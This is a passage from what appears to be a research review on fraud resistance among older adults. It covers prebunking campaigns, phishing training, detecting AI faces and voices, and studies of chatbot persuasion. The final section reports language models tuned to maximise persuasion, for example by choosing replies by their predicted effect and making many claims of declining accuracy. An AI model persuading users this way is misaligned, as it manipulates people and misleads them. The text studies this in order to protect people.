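The evidence that memory explains how long the effects last is good but incomplete. People who score well on the quiz may just be more attentive, and attentive people would judge posts better anyway. The booster experiment avoids this problem by assigning people to videos at random, but its results do not fully fit the model. Repeating the lesson improved memory at least as much as the explanation did, yet it barely improved judgement. The warning video did not make people more motivated, so it cannot show what would happen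 if a booster did.

Maertens and colleagues did not establish whether older people forget faster, and they examined age only in exploratory plots in their supplement. Their last experiment is still informative about older adults because half of the people who completed it were 55 or older. Their average age was 53, compared with 36 in the text experiment and 33 in the game experiment.

### Five months on Instagram

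*Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* reports the longest-lasting result, from an Instagram campaign in the United Kingdom. In February 2025, the researchers showed a 19-second advertisement about emotional manipulation to 375,597 users aged 18 to 34. The advertisement used an invented headline linking yoga to a "terrifying full body cancer" as its example. Google's Jigsaw unit funded the study and helped plan it.

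Instagram does not let advertisers assign users at random, so the researchers assigned them by birth month. Users who had given April, July or October did not see the video and served as the comparison group. One to ten days later, the researchers polled people on whether an invented headline used fearmongering or a false dilemma. Of 403 people who had watched the video, 60 per cent chose the correct answer, fearmongering, compared with 38 per cent of 403 people in the comparison group. Five months later the figures were 66 and 44 per cent. The gap was 21 percentage points in the first poll and 22 in the second.

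Birth month is a reasonable substitute for random assignment, because people born in April are probably no better at judging headlines than people born in May. But the researchers polled only those who had watched at least half the video, about 12 per cent of the users it reached, and applied no such filter to the comparison group. As with the YouTube advertisements, those who stayed to watch may have cared more about the subject. They were also more than twice as likely as the comparison group to answer the poll, though fewer than one in a hundred did, and about three times as likely to click a link to learn more. The researchers attribute the extra clicks to the video, but prior interest could equally explain them.

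This matters especially for the five-month result. Other researchers find that the effects of similar videos fade quickly, so a gap that stays the same for five months is what one would expect if much of it came from differences between the two groups that existed before the campaign. The campaign's average effect is also smaller than the headline 21-point gap. If the video caused the whole gap but did nothing for people who swiped past it, the average gain among everyone it reached was about 2.6 points.

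The result is also uncertain because it rests on a single question with two possible answers. The comparison group did worse than the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so something about the headline drew people towards the wrong answer, and another headline might have given a different gap. Both groups improved by about six points over the five months without another lesson. The researchers do not know whether any of the same people answered both polls, and only 244 viewers answered the second, compared with 432 people in the comparison group.

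### A staged call and a security tutorial

Trials of security training give shorter estimates. Bullée, Montoya and colleagues (2016), in *Telephone-based social engineering attacks*, tested a leaflet on 48 staff, with an average age of 38, at the University of Twente in the Netherlands. The leaflet explained how telephone scammers work, and staff also received a card holder printed with advice to beware of scams and verify all requests. One or two weeks later, a student phoned them, claimed that their computer was sending spam and asked them to download a program to fix it.

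In the comparison group, 12 of 26 people did as the caller asked. Among people who had received the leaflet, one of 11 did so after a week and six of 11 after two weeks. With so few people, the true rate at two weeks could be anywhere from about 23 to 83 per cent. Bullée and colleagues also counted anyone who could not remember the leaflet as part of the comparison group, which undid the random assignment.

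Everyone in the two-week group remembered receiving the warning, but six of them still obeyed the caller. The caller asked for a number on the back of their staff card, and the Federal Trade Commission's Scams Against Older Adults Advisory Group notes in *A Review of Scam Prevention Messaging Research* (2024) that the holder for the card also carried a warning. People can evidently remember receiving a warning without thinking of it during a call.

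Reinheimer, Aldag and colleagues studied a much longer lesson at a German land survey office in *An investigation of phishing awareness and education over time* (2020). All staff had to attend a three-to-four-hour tutorial on phishing (fraudulent messages with dangerous links or attachments), passwords and general security. Volunteers then sorted 20 pictures of emails, half of them phishing. The researchers tested different employees at each stage and analysed results from 409 people.

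Reinheimer and colleagues measured discernment with d′, which is how far apart genuine and fraudulent emails seem to people, in standard deviations. It rose from 1.11 before the tutorial to 2.13 straight after it, then was 1.60 at four months, 1.46 at six, 1.39 at eight and 1.55 at twelve. The improvement was statistically reliable at four months but not later, so they recommend a reminder after six months.

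About a third of the original gain in spotting phishing remained six months after the tutorial, and more than two fifths remained at twelve months. The American advisory group reports that staff were no better at six months than before the tutorial, but the groups tested at four and six months had only 34 and 37 people, so the trial could easily have missed a real benefit as small as the one that remained. The six-month rule for reminders is partly a result of the small sample, because a larger trial would have detected the remaining benefit for longer and led to a later recommended reminder.

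Reminders seemed to help. At six months, some employees received a text, a video or two interactive examples, which took roughly seven to ten minutes. Six months later, those the researchers could trace scored between about 1.8 and 2.0, compared with 1.55 for staff who had received only the tutorial. Each of these groups had between 12 and 17 people, though, and the researchers tested the scores against those from before the tutorial, not against those of colleagues who had no reminder.

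A related online course had a more lasting effect on students. Berens, Dimitrova and colleagues (2022), in *Phishing awareness and education*, required participants to pass an exercise after each of 12 chapters. Five months later, d′ was 2.47, slightly below the 2.66 measured just after the course and well above the initial 1.28. But participants' success with slightly misspelt web addresses rose from 46 to 71 per cent after the course, then fell to 42 per cent. The course took almost two hours, and the final results covered only 16 people.

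### The follow-ups compared

The rows below use different measures, so they show whether an effect lasted but cannot rank the lessons.

| Trial | Longest delay | What people did | What remained | With a booster | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maertens and colleagues, text | 29 days | Estimated scientific agreement | d = 0.28 (0.74 at first) | 0.48 | Average age 36 |
| Maertens and colleagues, game | 29 days | Rated misleading posts | No reliable effect | No reliable effect | Average age 33 |
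| Maertens and colleagues, last video trial | 29 days | Told manipulative posts from neutral ones | d = 0.23 (0.30 at first) | 0.25 to 0.44 | Average age 53 |
| Instagram campaign | 5 months | Named the technique in one headline | 22 points (21 at first) | Not tested | Aged 18–34 |
| Bullée and colleagues | 2 weeks | Answered a staged call | No effect detected | Not tested | Average age 38 |
| Reinheimer and colleagues | 12 months | Sorted emails | 43% of the first gain (may be chance) | Higher scores, in small groups | Ages not recorded; 60% of all staff over 50 |
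| Berens and colleagues | 5 months | Sorted emails | 86% of the first gain | Not tested | Average age 25 |
| Robb and Wendel | 4 weeks | Sorted emails | Clear at two weeks, may be chance at four | Not tested | American adults |
| Burke and colleagues | 6 months | Rated investment offers | No effect | Frauds about 10% less attractive | Average age 54 |
| Scheibe and colleagues | 4 weeks | Answered a staged call | Only the warning about a different scam still worked | Not tested | Past fraud victims |
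| Deng and colleagues | 1 month | Named tactics | No reliable effect | Not tested | Aged 50 and over |
| DeLiema and colleagues | 4 months | Replied to real fraudsters | 8.6% less repeat victimisation | 22.4% less, with five more mailings | Older victims of mail fraud |

Only the last two trials were designed to study older people. The participants in the trial with the longest delay were still employed and used email every day.

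### How dropout distorts the results

People drop out of long follow-ups, and those who stay are rarely typical. Suppose 100 people take a lesson. Three months later, the 50 who were keen still score 10 points higher, and the other 50 have forgotten everything. The true average gain is 5 points. If 40 of the keen people return for the test but only 10 of the others do, the average gain among those tested is 8 points.

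A comparison group does not solve the problem of people dropping out. If both groups lose the same kinds of people at the same rate, the comparison is fair, but the result applies only to the kinds of people who come back. If one group loses more people or different kinds of people, the comparison is also unfair.

In the last experiment by Maertens and colleagues, 60 per cent of participants had dropped out by the final test. The initial effect of 0.30 was based on all 5,703 people who took the first test, while the later figures were based on the 2,220 who finished, so part of the apparent retention could be due to differences between those who stayed and those who left. *When Awareness Fades and There Is No Support* (Berens, 2024) reports that a five-minute video about phishing still helped after eight weeks, but the analysis covered 22 of the study's 89 participants.

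Dropout can also hide a lasting effect by leaving too few people to detect it, which may have happened with the game. Among older adults, though, dropout probably makes the effects of training look longer-lasting than they are. People who go into hospital, stop using a computer or start to lose track of appointments are likely to miss the follow-up, and they may also forget the training sooner than others.

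### What ten years of boosters would involve

A person who takes a lesson at 70 may still need protection at 80, so the schedules below repeat boosters at intervals the trials suggest: two weeks for the video and the game, three months for Burke and colleagues' fraud lesson, and six months for the German tutorial.

| Schedule | Sessions in ten years | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 30-second video every two weeks | 260 | 2 hours 10 minutes |
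| 15-minute game, then a five-minute version every two weeks | 260 | 21 hours 50 minutes |
| Three-minute fraud lesson every three months | 40 | 2 hours |
| Tutorial of three and a half hours, then a ten-minute reminder every six months | 20 | 6 hours 40 minutes |

None of these would take much time, although the video covers only one technique, and covering five this way would take almost 11 hours. Getting people to keep coming back would be harder. If only 1 per cent of the remaining participants dropped out at each session after the first, 83 per cent would complete the six-monthly schedule but only 7 per cent the fortnightly one. The real losses could be much higher. Maertens and colleagues lost between a quarter and three fifths of participants in some groups within a month, despite rewarding them for taking part.

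Boosters may work better when learners don't have to seek them out. *Spotlight on Phishing* (2021) describes a programme in which people received fake phishing emails during their normal routine for about a year, and their responses kept improving. Retired people have no employer to arrange this for them.

These schedules also assume that the tenth booster has the same effect as the first. Maertens and colleagues suggest that forgetting may slow down after several boosters, which would allow longer gaps between them. However, the advisory group cites strong evidence that people stop noticing warnings they see repeatedly. Because repetition can also make a false claim more believable, the group recommends that reminders state what is true, for example that the government never asks for payment in gift cards. The content would also need updating, because a reminder about the frauds of 2026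 may not help much in 2036.

None of the trials in the table compared booster intervals in people over 70, so nobody knows whether they need a reminder every two weeks or every six months. Reinheimer and colleagues cite memory research in which older people took longer to learn material but then forgot it at about the same rate as younger people, which would call for a longer first lesson but the same reminder schedule. In the Australian study of corrections, however, people over 65 retained less, which suggests that they need more frequent reminders. Neither the memory research nor the Australian study involved fraud. More frequent reminders may also not be enough for everyone, since Burke and colleagues' booster did not detectably help the people with the lowest cognitive scores.

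## Recognising synthetic faces, voices and identities

A booster helps only if the lessons it repeats are still true. False urgency works much as it did decades ago, but a lesson on spotting AI-generated faces can go out of date as the software that makes them changes. Older adults judge headlines better than younger people do, but in experiments that include people over 50, they are generally worse at telling invented faces, voices and accounts from real ones.

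### A quiz about fake accounts

The largest trial of such training in older adults used *Spot the Troll*, a free online quiz built from accounts that predate today's AI. It shows eight social media profiles. Some belong to real people, and Russia's Internet Research Agency invented the others to influence American politics. Players guess whether each profile is real, then learn which details pointed to the right answer. Warning signs include extreme opinions, a profile picture of a young, attractive person, a lack of personal information, and posts only about famous people and national news.

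Lees, Banas and colleagues (2023), in *The Spot the Troll Quiz game increases accuracy*, tested the quiz on 2,847 Americans, 937 of whom came from a separate sample of people aged 60 and over. Several of the researchers work at Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, which made the quiz. They randomly assigned people to spend at least seven minutes either taking the quiz or playing the video game *Snake*. Everyone then judged eight new Twitter accounts, four real and four run by the Russian, Iranian or Venezuelan government. "Not sure" counted as a wrong answer.

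| Average result | After *Snake* | After the quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts classified correctly (of 8) | 3.82 | 4.25 |
| Trolls recognised (of 4) | 1.97 | 2.62 |
| Real accounts recognised (of 4) | 1.85 | 1.61 |
| Reliability of fake headlines (1 to 7) | 3.39 | 3.24 |
| Reliability of real headlines (1 to 7) | 4.95 | 4.92 |

After the quiz, people recognised more trolls but also mistook more real accounts for trolls. The study's discernment score implies that they correctly identified 66 per cent of the trolls, compared with 49 per cent after *Snake*, and wrongly labelled 49 per cent of the real accounts as trolls, compared with 38 per cent. The gap between the two rates therefore widened from 12 points to 17. Extra suspicion alone probably did not cause this, because it widens the gap most when the share of accounts people call trolls starts far from half, and the *Snake* group's share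 was already close to half. So the quiz seems to have taught people something about telling trolls from real accounts, while also making them a good deal more suspicious in general.

Older participants classified the accounts less accurately, especially if they were Republicans, but the quiz helped them as much as it helped younger people. This is stronger evidence than the age comparisons for *Bad News*, because the trial deliberately recruited hundreds of people over 60 and had a comparison group.

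The quiz also made people slightly more sceptical of fake headlines, which it had not covered. It did not reduce their trust in real headlines, but there were only two of these, so a small loss would have been hard to detect. As its designers intended, the quiz lowered people's confidence that they could spot fake accounts, from 4.50 to 3.91 on a seven-point scale. Lower confidence could help against fraud, where overconfidence is dangerous.

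Lees and colleagues also followed 505 Twitter users who had posted their quiz scores in 2020. Afterwards, they shared other people's posts about 26 per cent less often. However, these users had chosen to take the quiz, and they shared just as many posts from accounts that later disappeared from Twitter, a rough sign of an unreliable source.

It is doubtful that any of this would help much against a synthetic persona. The trolls in the test were active in 2017, and participants judged them soon after the quiz. A troll also has to argue about politics in public, whereas a fraudster can talk privately about whatever interests the target. The woman in the widower's radio group is about his age and would rather discuss valves than national news, so most of the quiz's warning signs would not apply to her. Clemson University's *Media Forensics Hub launches updated “Spot the Troll” quiz* describes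 a newer version that covers online deception and fraud more broadly, but the trial tested the original.

### AI-generated faces at different ages

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, asked 1,664 people aged 20 to 69 to judge 20 portraits each. Half were photographs. The rest were recreations of real photographs that OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3 had made in July 2025. People got 85 per cent right on average, but Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, break the results down by age:

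| Age | 20s | 30s | 40s | 50s | 60s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 88.5% | 87.7% | 80.5% | 71.8% | 65.9% |

No age group leaned towards calling portraits real or artificial, so people in their sixties misjudged roughly a third of the AI portraits and roughly a third of the real photographs.

Accuracy fell by 0.61 percentage points per year of age on phones and by 0.23 on computers. Between the ages of 20 and 65, that adds up to a drop of about 27 points on a phone and 10 on a computer. Few older participants used a computer, and those who did may have been more comfortable with technology, so the screen may not explain the difference. Still, looking at a new friend's picture on a larger screen takes little effort and might help.

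Accuracy also fell faster with age for ChatGPT-4o's portraits, which were harder to spot, than for Imagen 3's. Better software may therefore widen the gap between young and old, at least until people of all ages can no longer spot the fakes. These figures could also overstate how accurate older people are in general, because participants found the test through online communities and social media, and nobody was over 69.

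AI models can now tell AI-generated portraits from real photographs better than people can. In July 2026, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol got 92.8 per cent right. Anthropic's claude-fable-5 identified every AI portrait but mislabelled 23 per cent of the real photographs as artificial, so a relative who relied on it would get many false alarms.

### Training people to recognise AI faces

Two recent studies used StyleGAN3, a generator whose faces seem much harder to spot than ChatGPT-4o's. In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025), ordinary people with no training identified only 31 per cent of the artificial faces. They were more likely to call a face artificial when it was real, which means the artificial faces looked more real to them than the real ones did.

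A new group received about five minutes of training, in which they saw six artificial faces with visible flaws, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth or an odd hairline, and then judged ten faces with feedback. Afterwards they caught 51 per cent of the artificial faces but also rejected about half of the real ones, so they did no better than chance. The training had corrected a mistaken impression but had not given them a usable skill. "Super-recognisers", who are exceptionally good with faces, improved from 41 to 64 per cent, which was clearly better than chance.

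Teaching people to look for flaws may be the wrong approach. In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) trained 45 people to use their overall impression of a face. Artificial faces tend to be "hyperaverage", meaning more symmetrical, proportional and attractive than real ones, but less distinctive, memorable and expressive. Untrained people notice these qualities but draw the wrong conclusion from them, and often mistake an odd-looking face for an artificial one.

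Participants rated about 100 faces on these six qualities and learned which faces were artificial, but had to work out for themselves how the two were related. In one test they picked the artificial face out of three, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. *People can learn to spot AI faces* (Dawel, Mah and colleagues) reports that accuracy on this test rose from 40 to 80 per cent after about an hour's practice, and that everyone improved. A Canadian laboratory found equally strong results, and the training also worked online.

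This is much better than Gray and colleagues' result with the same generator, but the training also took about twelve times as long, which may explain part of the difference. The test was also easier than real life in one respect, because participants knew that exactly one of the three faces was artificial, whereas someone looking at a single profile picture doesn't know whether it is real. And because participants had to pick one face, the test could not measure whether the training had made them doubt real ones.

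Neither study shows how the training would affect a 70-year-old. Gray and colleagues limited their ordinary participants to people aged 18 to 60. Dawel and colleagues say they do not yet know whether their method works for older adults, how long the benefit lasts or whether it carries over to other generators.

### How older adults trust and remember artificial faces

People who do not suspect that a face is artificial may still respond to it differently. In *Associative Memory and Trustworthiness of Artificial Faces in Young and Older Adults*, Alberts and Castel (2025) showed 36 faces to 96 people aged 18 to 29 and 96 people aged 54 to 81 (average age 69). Half the faces were artificial, but the researchers did not mention this. Participants rated how trustworthy each face looked from 0 to 10, before and after learning that some faces belonged to people who had committed a scam.

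Younger adults rated their trust in the real faces at 4.97 on average and in the artificial ones at 3.83. Older adults trusted both kinds more, at 5.39 and 5.14, and the difference between their two ratings could be due to chance. They may not have noticed anything unusual about the artificial faces, or they may have noticed and not minded. Alberts and Castel find the first explanation plausible, because other studies suggest that older and younger people distrust faces labelled as computer-generated to a similar degree.

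In the memory test, participants had to recall whether each face had been labelled a scammer. Younger adults answered correctly for 72 per cent of the real faces and 64 per cent of the artificial ones. Older adults scored 68 and 62 per cent, but their difference between real and artificial faces was not statistically reliable. Because the two gaps are so similar, at 8 and 6 percentage points, this contrast between the age groups is less convincing than the one in trust.

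More encouragingly, older people remembered who was a scammer about as well as younger people did, and both groups trusted those faces less afterwards. But both groups also became slightly less trusting of unlabelled faces. Remembering a scammer's face is also little help against someone who can generate a new one for the next attempt.

The artificial faces came from a 2015 study that used a program called FaceGen, rather than modern AI, to turn photographs into computer-generated versions. Today's AI-generated portraits look much more like photographs, so younger people may no longer have the advantage they had with these faces.

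### Cloned voices

The success of a call that imitates a grandchild depends mostly on whether the copied voice passes for the original. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, found that listeners judged a clone and its original to be the same person about 80 per cent of the time, and recognised a voice as AI-generated only about 60 per cent of the time.

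Public awareness of AI voices seems to have made people more suspicious without making them better listeners. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, ran an online game in which 1,768 people judged recordings as real or fake, and compared the results with the same game in 2021. Accuracy on fake voices had barely changed (72.9 per cent then, 71.2 per cent now), but accuracy on real voices had fallen from 72.7 to 64.1 per cent. More than a third of the time, players now took a real human voice for a fake. (One of the two researchers also works for Resemble AI, a company that sells synthetic voices.)

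Players learned the answer after every recording, which seemed to help a little. They were right 67 per cent of the time in their first five rounds and 71 per cent after more than 15, but improved no further after about 20. Feedback may not explain all of this gain, because most players soon gave up and those who carried on may have been better from the start. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes a large experiment in English and Mandarin in which hearing examples of fake voices beforehand also helped only slightly.

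Müller and Choong found no meaningful trend with age, but their age analysis covered only people aged 18 to 49. In the 2021 game, older players had done worse. To find out why, Herrmann and Cui (2025), in *Impaired Prosodic Processing but Not Hearing Function*, compared 60 people aged 54 to 79 with 58 people aged 22 to 38, using sentences spoken by people or by Google's speech software. The older group was worse at telling the human speech from the synthetic speech.

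As people age, many first stop hearing high-pitched sounds, so Herrmann and Cui removed everything above 4 kHz from some of the recordings. If younger people had been relying on those sounds, they should have lost their advantage, but they kept it. In a second experiment, people who could tell a speaker's emotion from the rise and fall of the voice were also better at recognising AI speech. This suggests that the difficulty lies more in interpreting intonation than in hearing it. But the study excluded anyone with a hearing aid, so it provides little evidence about people with serious hearing loss.

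Most of these tests probably leave out important features of a real call from a "grandson". *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* tested listeners who did not know the speakers, and it points out that a clone may be less convincing to someone who knows the original voice well. A grandmother may therefore do better than 60 per cent. She may also do worse, because the participants could concentrate on listening for signs of AI, while she has just been told that her grandson is in a police cell. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), a study of telephone scams, notes that most experiments use short clips without any such context.

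Training people to spot synthetic faces may also do little to help them spot synthetic voices. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, found that people could detect both better than chance, but concluded that the ability does not generalise from one to the other. Similarly, Robb and Wendel's lesson helped with emails but not with text messages.

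### Written messages and long correspondence

AI-written text gives people even fewer cues to check, because it has no lip movements or intonation. In *Eroding the Truth-Default* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 154 people judged short news texts and, on average, rated human and AI writing as equally likely to come from a machine. The AI texts came from models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, which are now several generations old. The study did not cover personal messages, where a stranger's odd phrasing might be more noticeable or might be mistaken for shyness.

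Participants in all these experiments had to judge a stranger quickly. In romance fraud, the target has weeks to stop thinking of the other person as a stranger, and that time may itself make the persona more convincing. Alberts and Castel cite research in which older adults judged trustworthiness by how familiar something felt, rather than by whether they remembered it being trustworthy. After seven weeks of voice notes, the woman from the radio group would feel very familiar, and so might seem trustworthy.

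A test of training against this kind of fraud would have to let the relationship develop and then measure whether people complied with a request. Ideally it would compare AI correspondents with human ones. If AI proved as good as people at winning trust, fraudsters could run far more of these friendships at once, because they would no longer need a person to write each message. But the target's best response would not change, so the widower should keep his £900 whether a program or a person is writing to him.

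### Why the signs expire

Some generators improve by removing the signs that their output is synthetic. During StyleGAN3's training, one network produces faces and a second learns to tell them from photographs. Whenever the second finds a reliable difference, the first is adjusted to reduce it. A flaw obvious enough to describe in a leaflet is therefore unlikely to last long. According to PsyPost's *Why most people fail to spot AI generated faces*, distorted teeth and strange backgrounds have largely disappeared, but odd teeth were still among the examples in Gray and colleagues' lesson.

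Voices have changed in a similar way. Müller and Choong's players caught 75 per cent of the fakes from older types of system, but only 65 per cent of those from commercial services and newer systems built on language models. The average has stayed steady since 2021 despite this decline because the new game also included many older systems.

Outdated advice can make people overconfident. In Kim and Kim's study of phone users, people who felt sure they could detect AI images were more accurate, perhaps because the portraits still had a painted look that some had learned to recognise. In Dawel and colleagues' earlier research, which used more realistic faces, the most confident people made the most mistakes. Alberts and Castel suggest teaching older adults to notice mechanical-sounding voices and irregular blinking, but this seems risky if newer fakes no longer have those flaws.

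Dawel and colleagues hope that overall impressions will remain useful cues for longer than flaws, because generators by their nature produce average-looking faces. That may be true of typical output, but a fraudster needs only one good picture and can generate hundreds, then choose the plainest and most lopsided. Stealing a real person's holiday photographs is even easier, and training in AI detection would not help people spot those.

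Even a person who could detect every synthetic face and voice would still have to decide whom to trust with money. Many fraudsters are human, and an honest clinic may use a synthetic voice to confirm an appointment.

### Checking without detecting

Calling back on a known number removes the need to judge whether a voice is real, because a fraudster with a perfect clone of a grandson's voice still cannot answer the grandson's phone. The rule stays the same as the software improves, and an 85-year-old with poor hearing can apply it as well as a sound engineer.

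*Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* (LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues, 2025) found that many older people already do something similar. The researchers held six focus groups about scams in which AI impersonates a relative, with 37 people aged 70 to 94 at an independent living facility in the north-eastern United States. Participants described three kinds of protection, all of which relied to some extent on younger family members.

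Some participants avoided unknown callers altogether. One followed a grandson's advice that anyone with something important to say will leave a message. This keeps fraudsters away, but participants said it had also made them miss important information, such as urgent medical notifications.

Others contacted relatives directly to check a story. One participant would ask the caller who else in the family knew about the emergency, and then ring those people. This is sensible because a grandson who really had been arrested could not answer his phone, but his mother probably could. Participants worried about what they would do if nobody answered.

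Many had also agreed on a code word with their family, or planned to ask something only a relative would know. When a supposed grandson called one woman, she asked which of her three grandsons he was, and he hung up. Her question worked because the caller had no particular grandson in mind. A fraudster who has cloned a grandson's voice will know his name, and may well have found his dog's name online. A code word is safer than such questions if the family has never written it anywhere public and the older person can remember it.

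LaRubbio and colleagues point out that people will use shared knowledge only if they recognise that a call is suspicious, which becomes harder as the technology improves. The solution may be to ask for the code word whenever a caller wants money, however the voice sounds. Suppose a woman notices 60 per cent of cloned voices, as in Barrington and colleagues' tests. If she asks only when a voice sounds wrong, four in ten fraudulent callers will never have to give the code word. Asking at every request for money would test those callers too, and would delay a genuine grandson by only a few seconds.

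People might not follow such a rule under pressure. LaRubbio and colleagues recorded what participants did or said they would do, but did not test whether it works. The staged calls that AARP, Scheibe and the Dutch researchers used to test warnings did not include code words either. Researchers could ask consenting families to choose a word, wait three months and then play the grandparent a cloned voice with an urgent story. Many grandparents might fail to ask for the word, given that more than half of the Dutch staff obeyed a caller two weeks after a warning they still remembered. The test would be harder if the caller sobbed that he was too frightened to think of the word.

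Neither method works when the person is invented. The widower has no independent number for his friend from the radio group, and they share no history from before the deception. A daughter could still help if he showed her the messages before sending any money, because she has not spent seven weeks growing fond of the writer. But he would need to have someone to ask and be willing to admit to the friendship. The people in the focus groups often had grandchildren to turn to, while many of those most exposed to an invented companion may not.

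## Resisting an AI that argues or sells in conversation

A shopping assistant is usually what it appears to be, so calling back on a known number or asking for a code word doesn't help the customer. She has to judge the advice itself during the conversation.

A chatbot selling stairlifts can respond to a customer's particular worries. If a woman of 74 asks whether the rail will damage her wall, it can answer in seconds, move on to her next worry and bring up the hip operation she mentioned earlier. A brochure that doesn't mention walls would leave her with that doubt. The company that runs the chatbot can also record which replies led to sales and tune it to give more replies like them. Researchers have measured how much each of these abilities adds to persuasion, though mostly in studies of political opinions.

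### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement out of 100, discussed it for an average of nine minutes with a language model instructed to persuade them, and then rated it again. In two of the three experiments, some people instead read a 200-word argument by the same model. Compared with people who received no persuasion, those who read the argument changed their ratings by about seven points and those who had the conversation by ten or slightly more.

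| Change | Extra shift in opinion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a written argument | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Choosing each reply by its predicted effect | 2.3 (open models), 0.6 (commercial models) |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

Developers can make a chatbot more persuasive by choosing its replies according to their predicted effect. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a second model to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one predicted to shift opinion most. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about six points to about nine, which made it as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o. A company with records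 of how earlier conversations changed people's opinions would therefore not need the most advanced AI to run a persuasive chatbot.

Personal information made little difference, even when the model had people's opinions, their reasons, their age and their party. Most of the advantage seems to come from the model's ability to reply.

A month after people talked to GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained. A similar share of the effect of the text lesson on climate science remained after 29 days. The two measures differ, but a chatbot's persuasion does not obviously wear off sooner than training against persuasion.

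Hackenburg and colleagues compared styles of argument and found that supplying facts and evidence worked best. Chatbots told to appeal to the listener's moral values did worse than those simply told to be persuasive. In general, the more checkable claims a chatbot made, the more it changed people's minds. When told to use facts, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation.

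An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals, rated 81 per cent of the claims as accurate. Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose, and instructing that version of GPT-4o to use facts cut its accuracy from 78 to 62 per cent. But telling a chatbot to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims. David Rand, who worked on the study, points out in an AIhub article that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission".

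This is a problem for technique-based training. Lessons on emotional language, scapegoating or false urgency don't prepare people for a chatbot that can persuade without them. A listener also can't check 25 claims in nine minutes, especially if her thinking has slowed with age.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of methods would shift opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. They doubt many people would sit through such a conversation about politics unless someone paid them. But shoppers often start the conversation themselves and want information.

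### Elections and unfamiliar questions

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots on almost 6,000 people before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Each person talked to an AI that supported one of the two main candidates, and rated their preference between the two on a 100-point scale. Afterwards, the groups that had talked to opposing AIs were 2.9 points further apart in the United States, 10.0 in Canada and 9.9 in Poland. Because the AIs pushed the groups in opposite directions, a single conversation moved people about half as far on average.

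Facts mattered here too. When the AI avoided facts and evidence, the gap shrank to about four points in Canada and two in Poland.

The gap was much larger, at 22.7 points, among 193 people without extreme views on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. Choosing a first hearing aid is probably more like deciding on that proposal than voting for president, because few buyers start with a firm opinion.

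According to Nature Asia, the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Knowing this evidently did not cancel the effect.

These experiments also offer a rare clue about age. In an exploratory analysis of the Polish data, Lin and colleagues found that age predicted the size of the effect better than any other characteristic, and that older people were persuaded less. In Canada, trust in AI was the best predictor, and people who trusted AI more were persuaded more. The Polish result is mildly reassuring, but it may only reflect older voters' firmer political loyalties, which would not help them resist an AI selling a product.

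### A warning just before the chat

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested whether a few sentences of warning could make people harder to persuade. They ran two experiments with a total of 3,208 Americans. Before chatting with an AI, some participants read that language models can sound confident and persuasive without being accurate or balanced. They also read that these models make honest mistakes, but that people can also "prompt" them to persuade or manipulate. The warning added that the models may present information selectively and emphasise one side.

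This was less than a full inoculation, because it included no weakened example. It taught a motive and, in general terms, a tactic.

In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The AI argued against each person's initial view, or for a random side if that view was near the middle. Everyone answered the same questions before and after the conversation, which lasted at least three exchanges.

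Across both experiments, the warning cut the change in attitudes by 48.1 per cent (95% confidence interval 36.8 to 59.5), or about two points out of 100. As far as the data could show, it worked about equally well across topics and against both kinds of appeal.

In the second experiment, another group read the same warning and also learned which side the AI would take. For example, some people read that the AI had instructions to make them agree that the country would have fewer problems with more emphasis on traditional family ties. This extra information made no detectable difference. The general warning reduced the change by 3.2 points and the specific one by 3.5, though the result for the general warning narrowly missed statistical significance in this experiment. If a general warning is enough, trainers don't need to know which way a particular chatbot will lean, which they cannot know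 in advance.

The warning did not significantly reduce people's trust in AI, which fell by 0.8 points on a 100-point scale. Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that the warning protected people against persuasion without putting them off AI. But every chatbot in the experiments was trying to persuade, so there was no balanced or helpful one for comparison. A warned person might also resist a chatbot that rightly urges them to see a doctor about chest pain. Orchinik and Rand say researchers still need to test how the warning affects persuasion that benefits people.

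The figure of 48 per cent could be too low or too high. People who give an extreme answer tend to give a more moderate one when asked again, and the AI nearly always argued in that direction. So some of the measured change was probably not persuasion, and a warning could not have prevented it. But people who have just read that an AI may manipulate them might stick to their first answer to avoid looking gullible.

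It is less clear whether the result applies to older adults at home. The participants came from an online panel, the topics were political, and the warning appeared immediately before the conversation. Orchinik and Rand did not test people again later or report results by age. An older adult who hears the same warning at a library talk would have to remember it months later when asking a chatbot about annuities. Tools that flag manipulation during a chat would not rely on people remembering a warning, but the protection would then come from the tool rather than from training.

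### Playing the part of a language model

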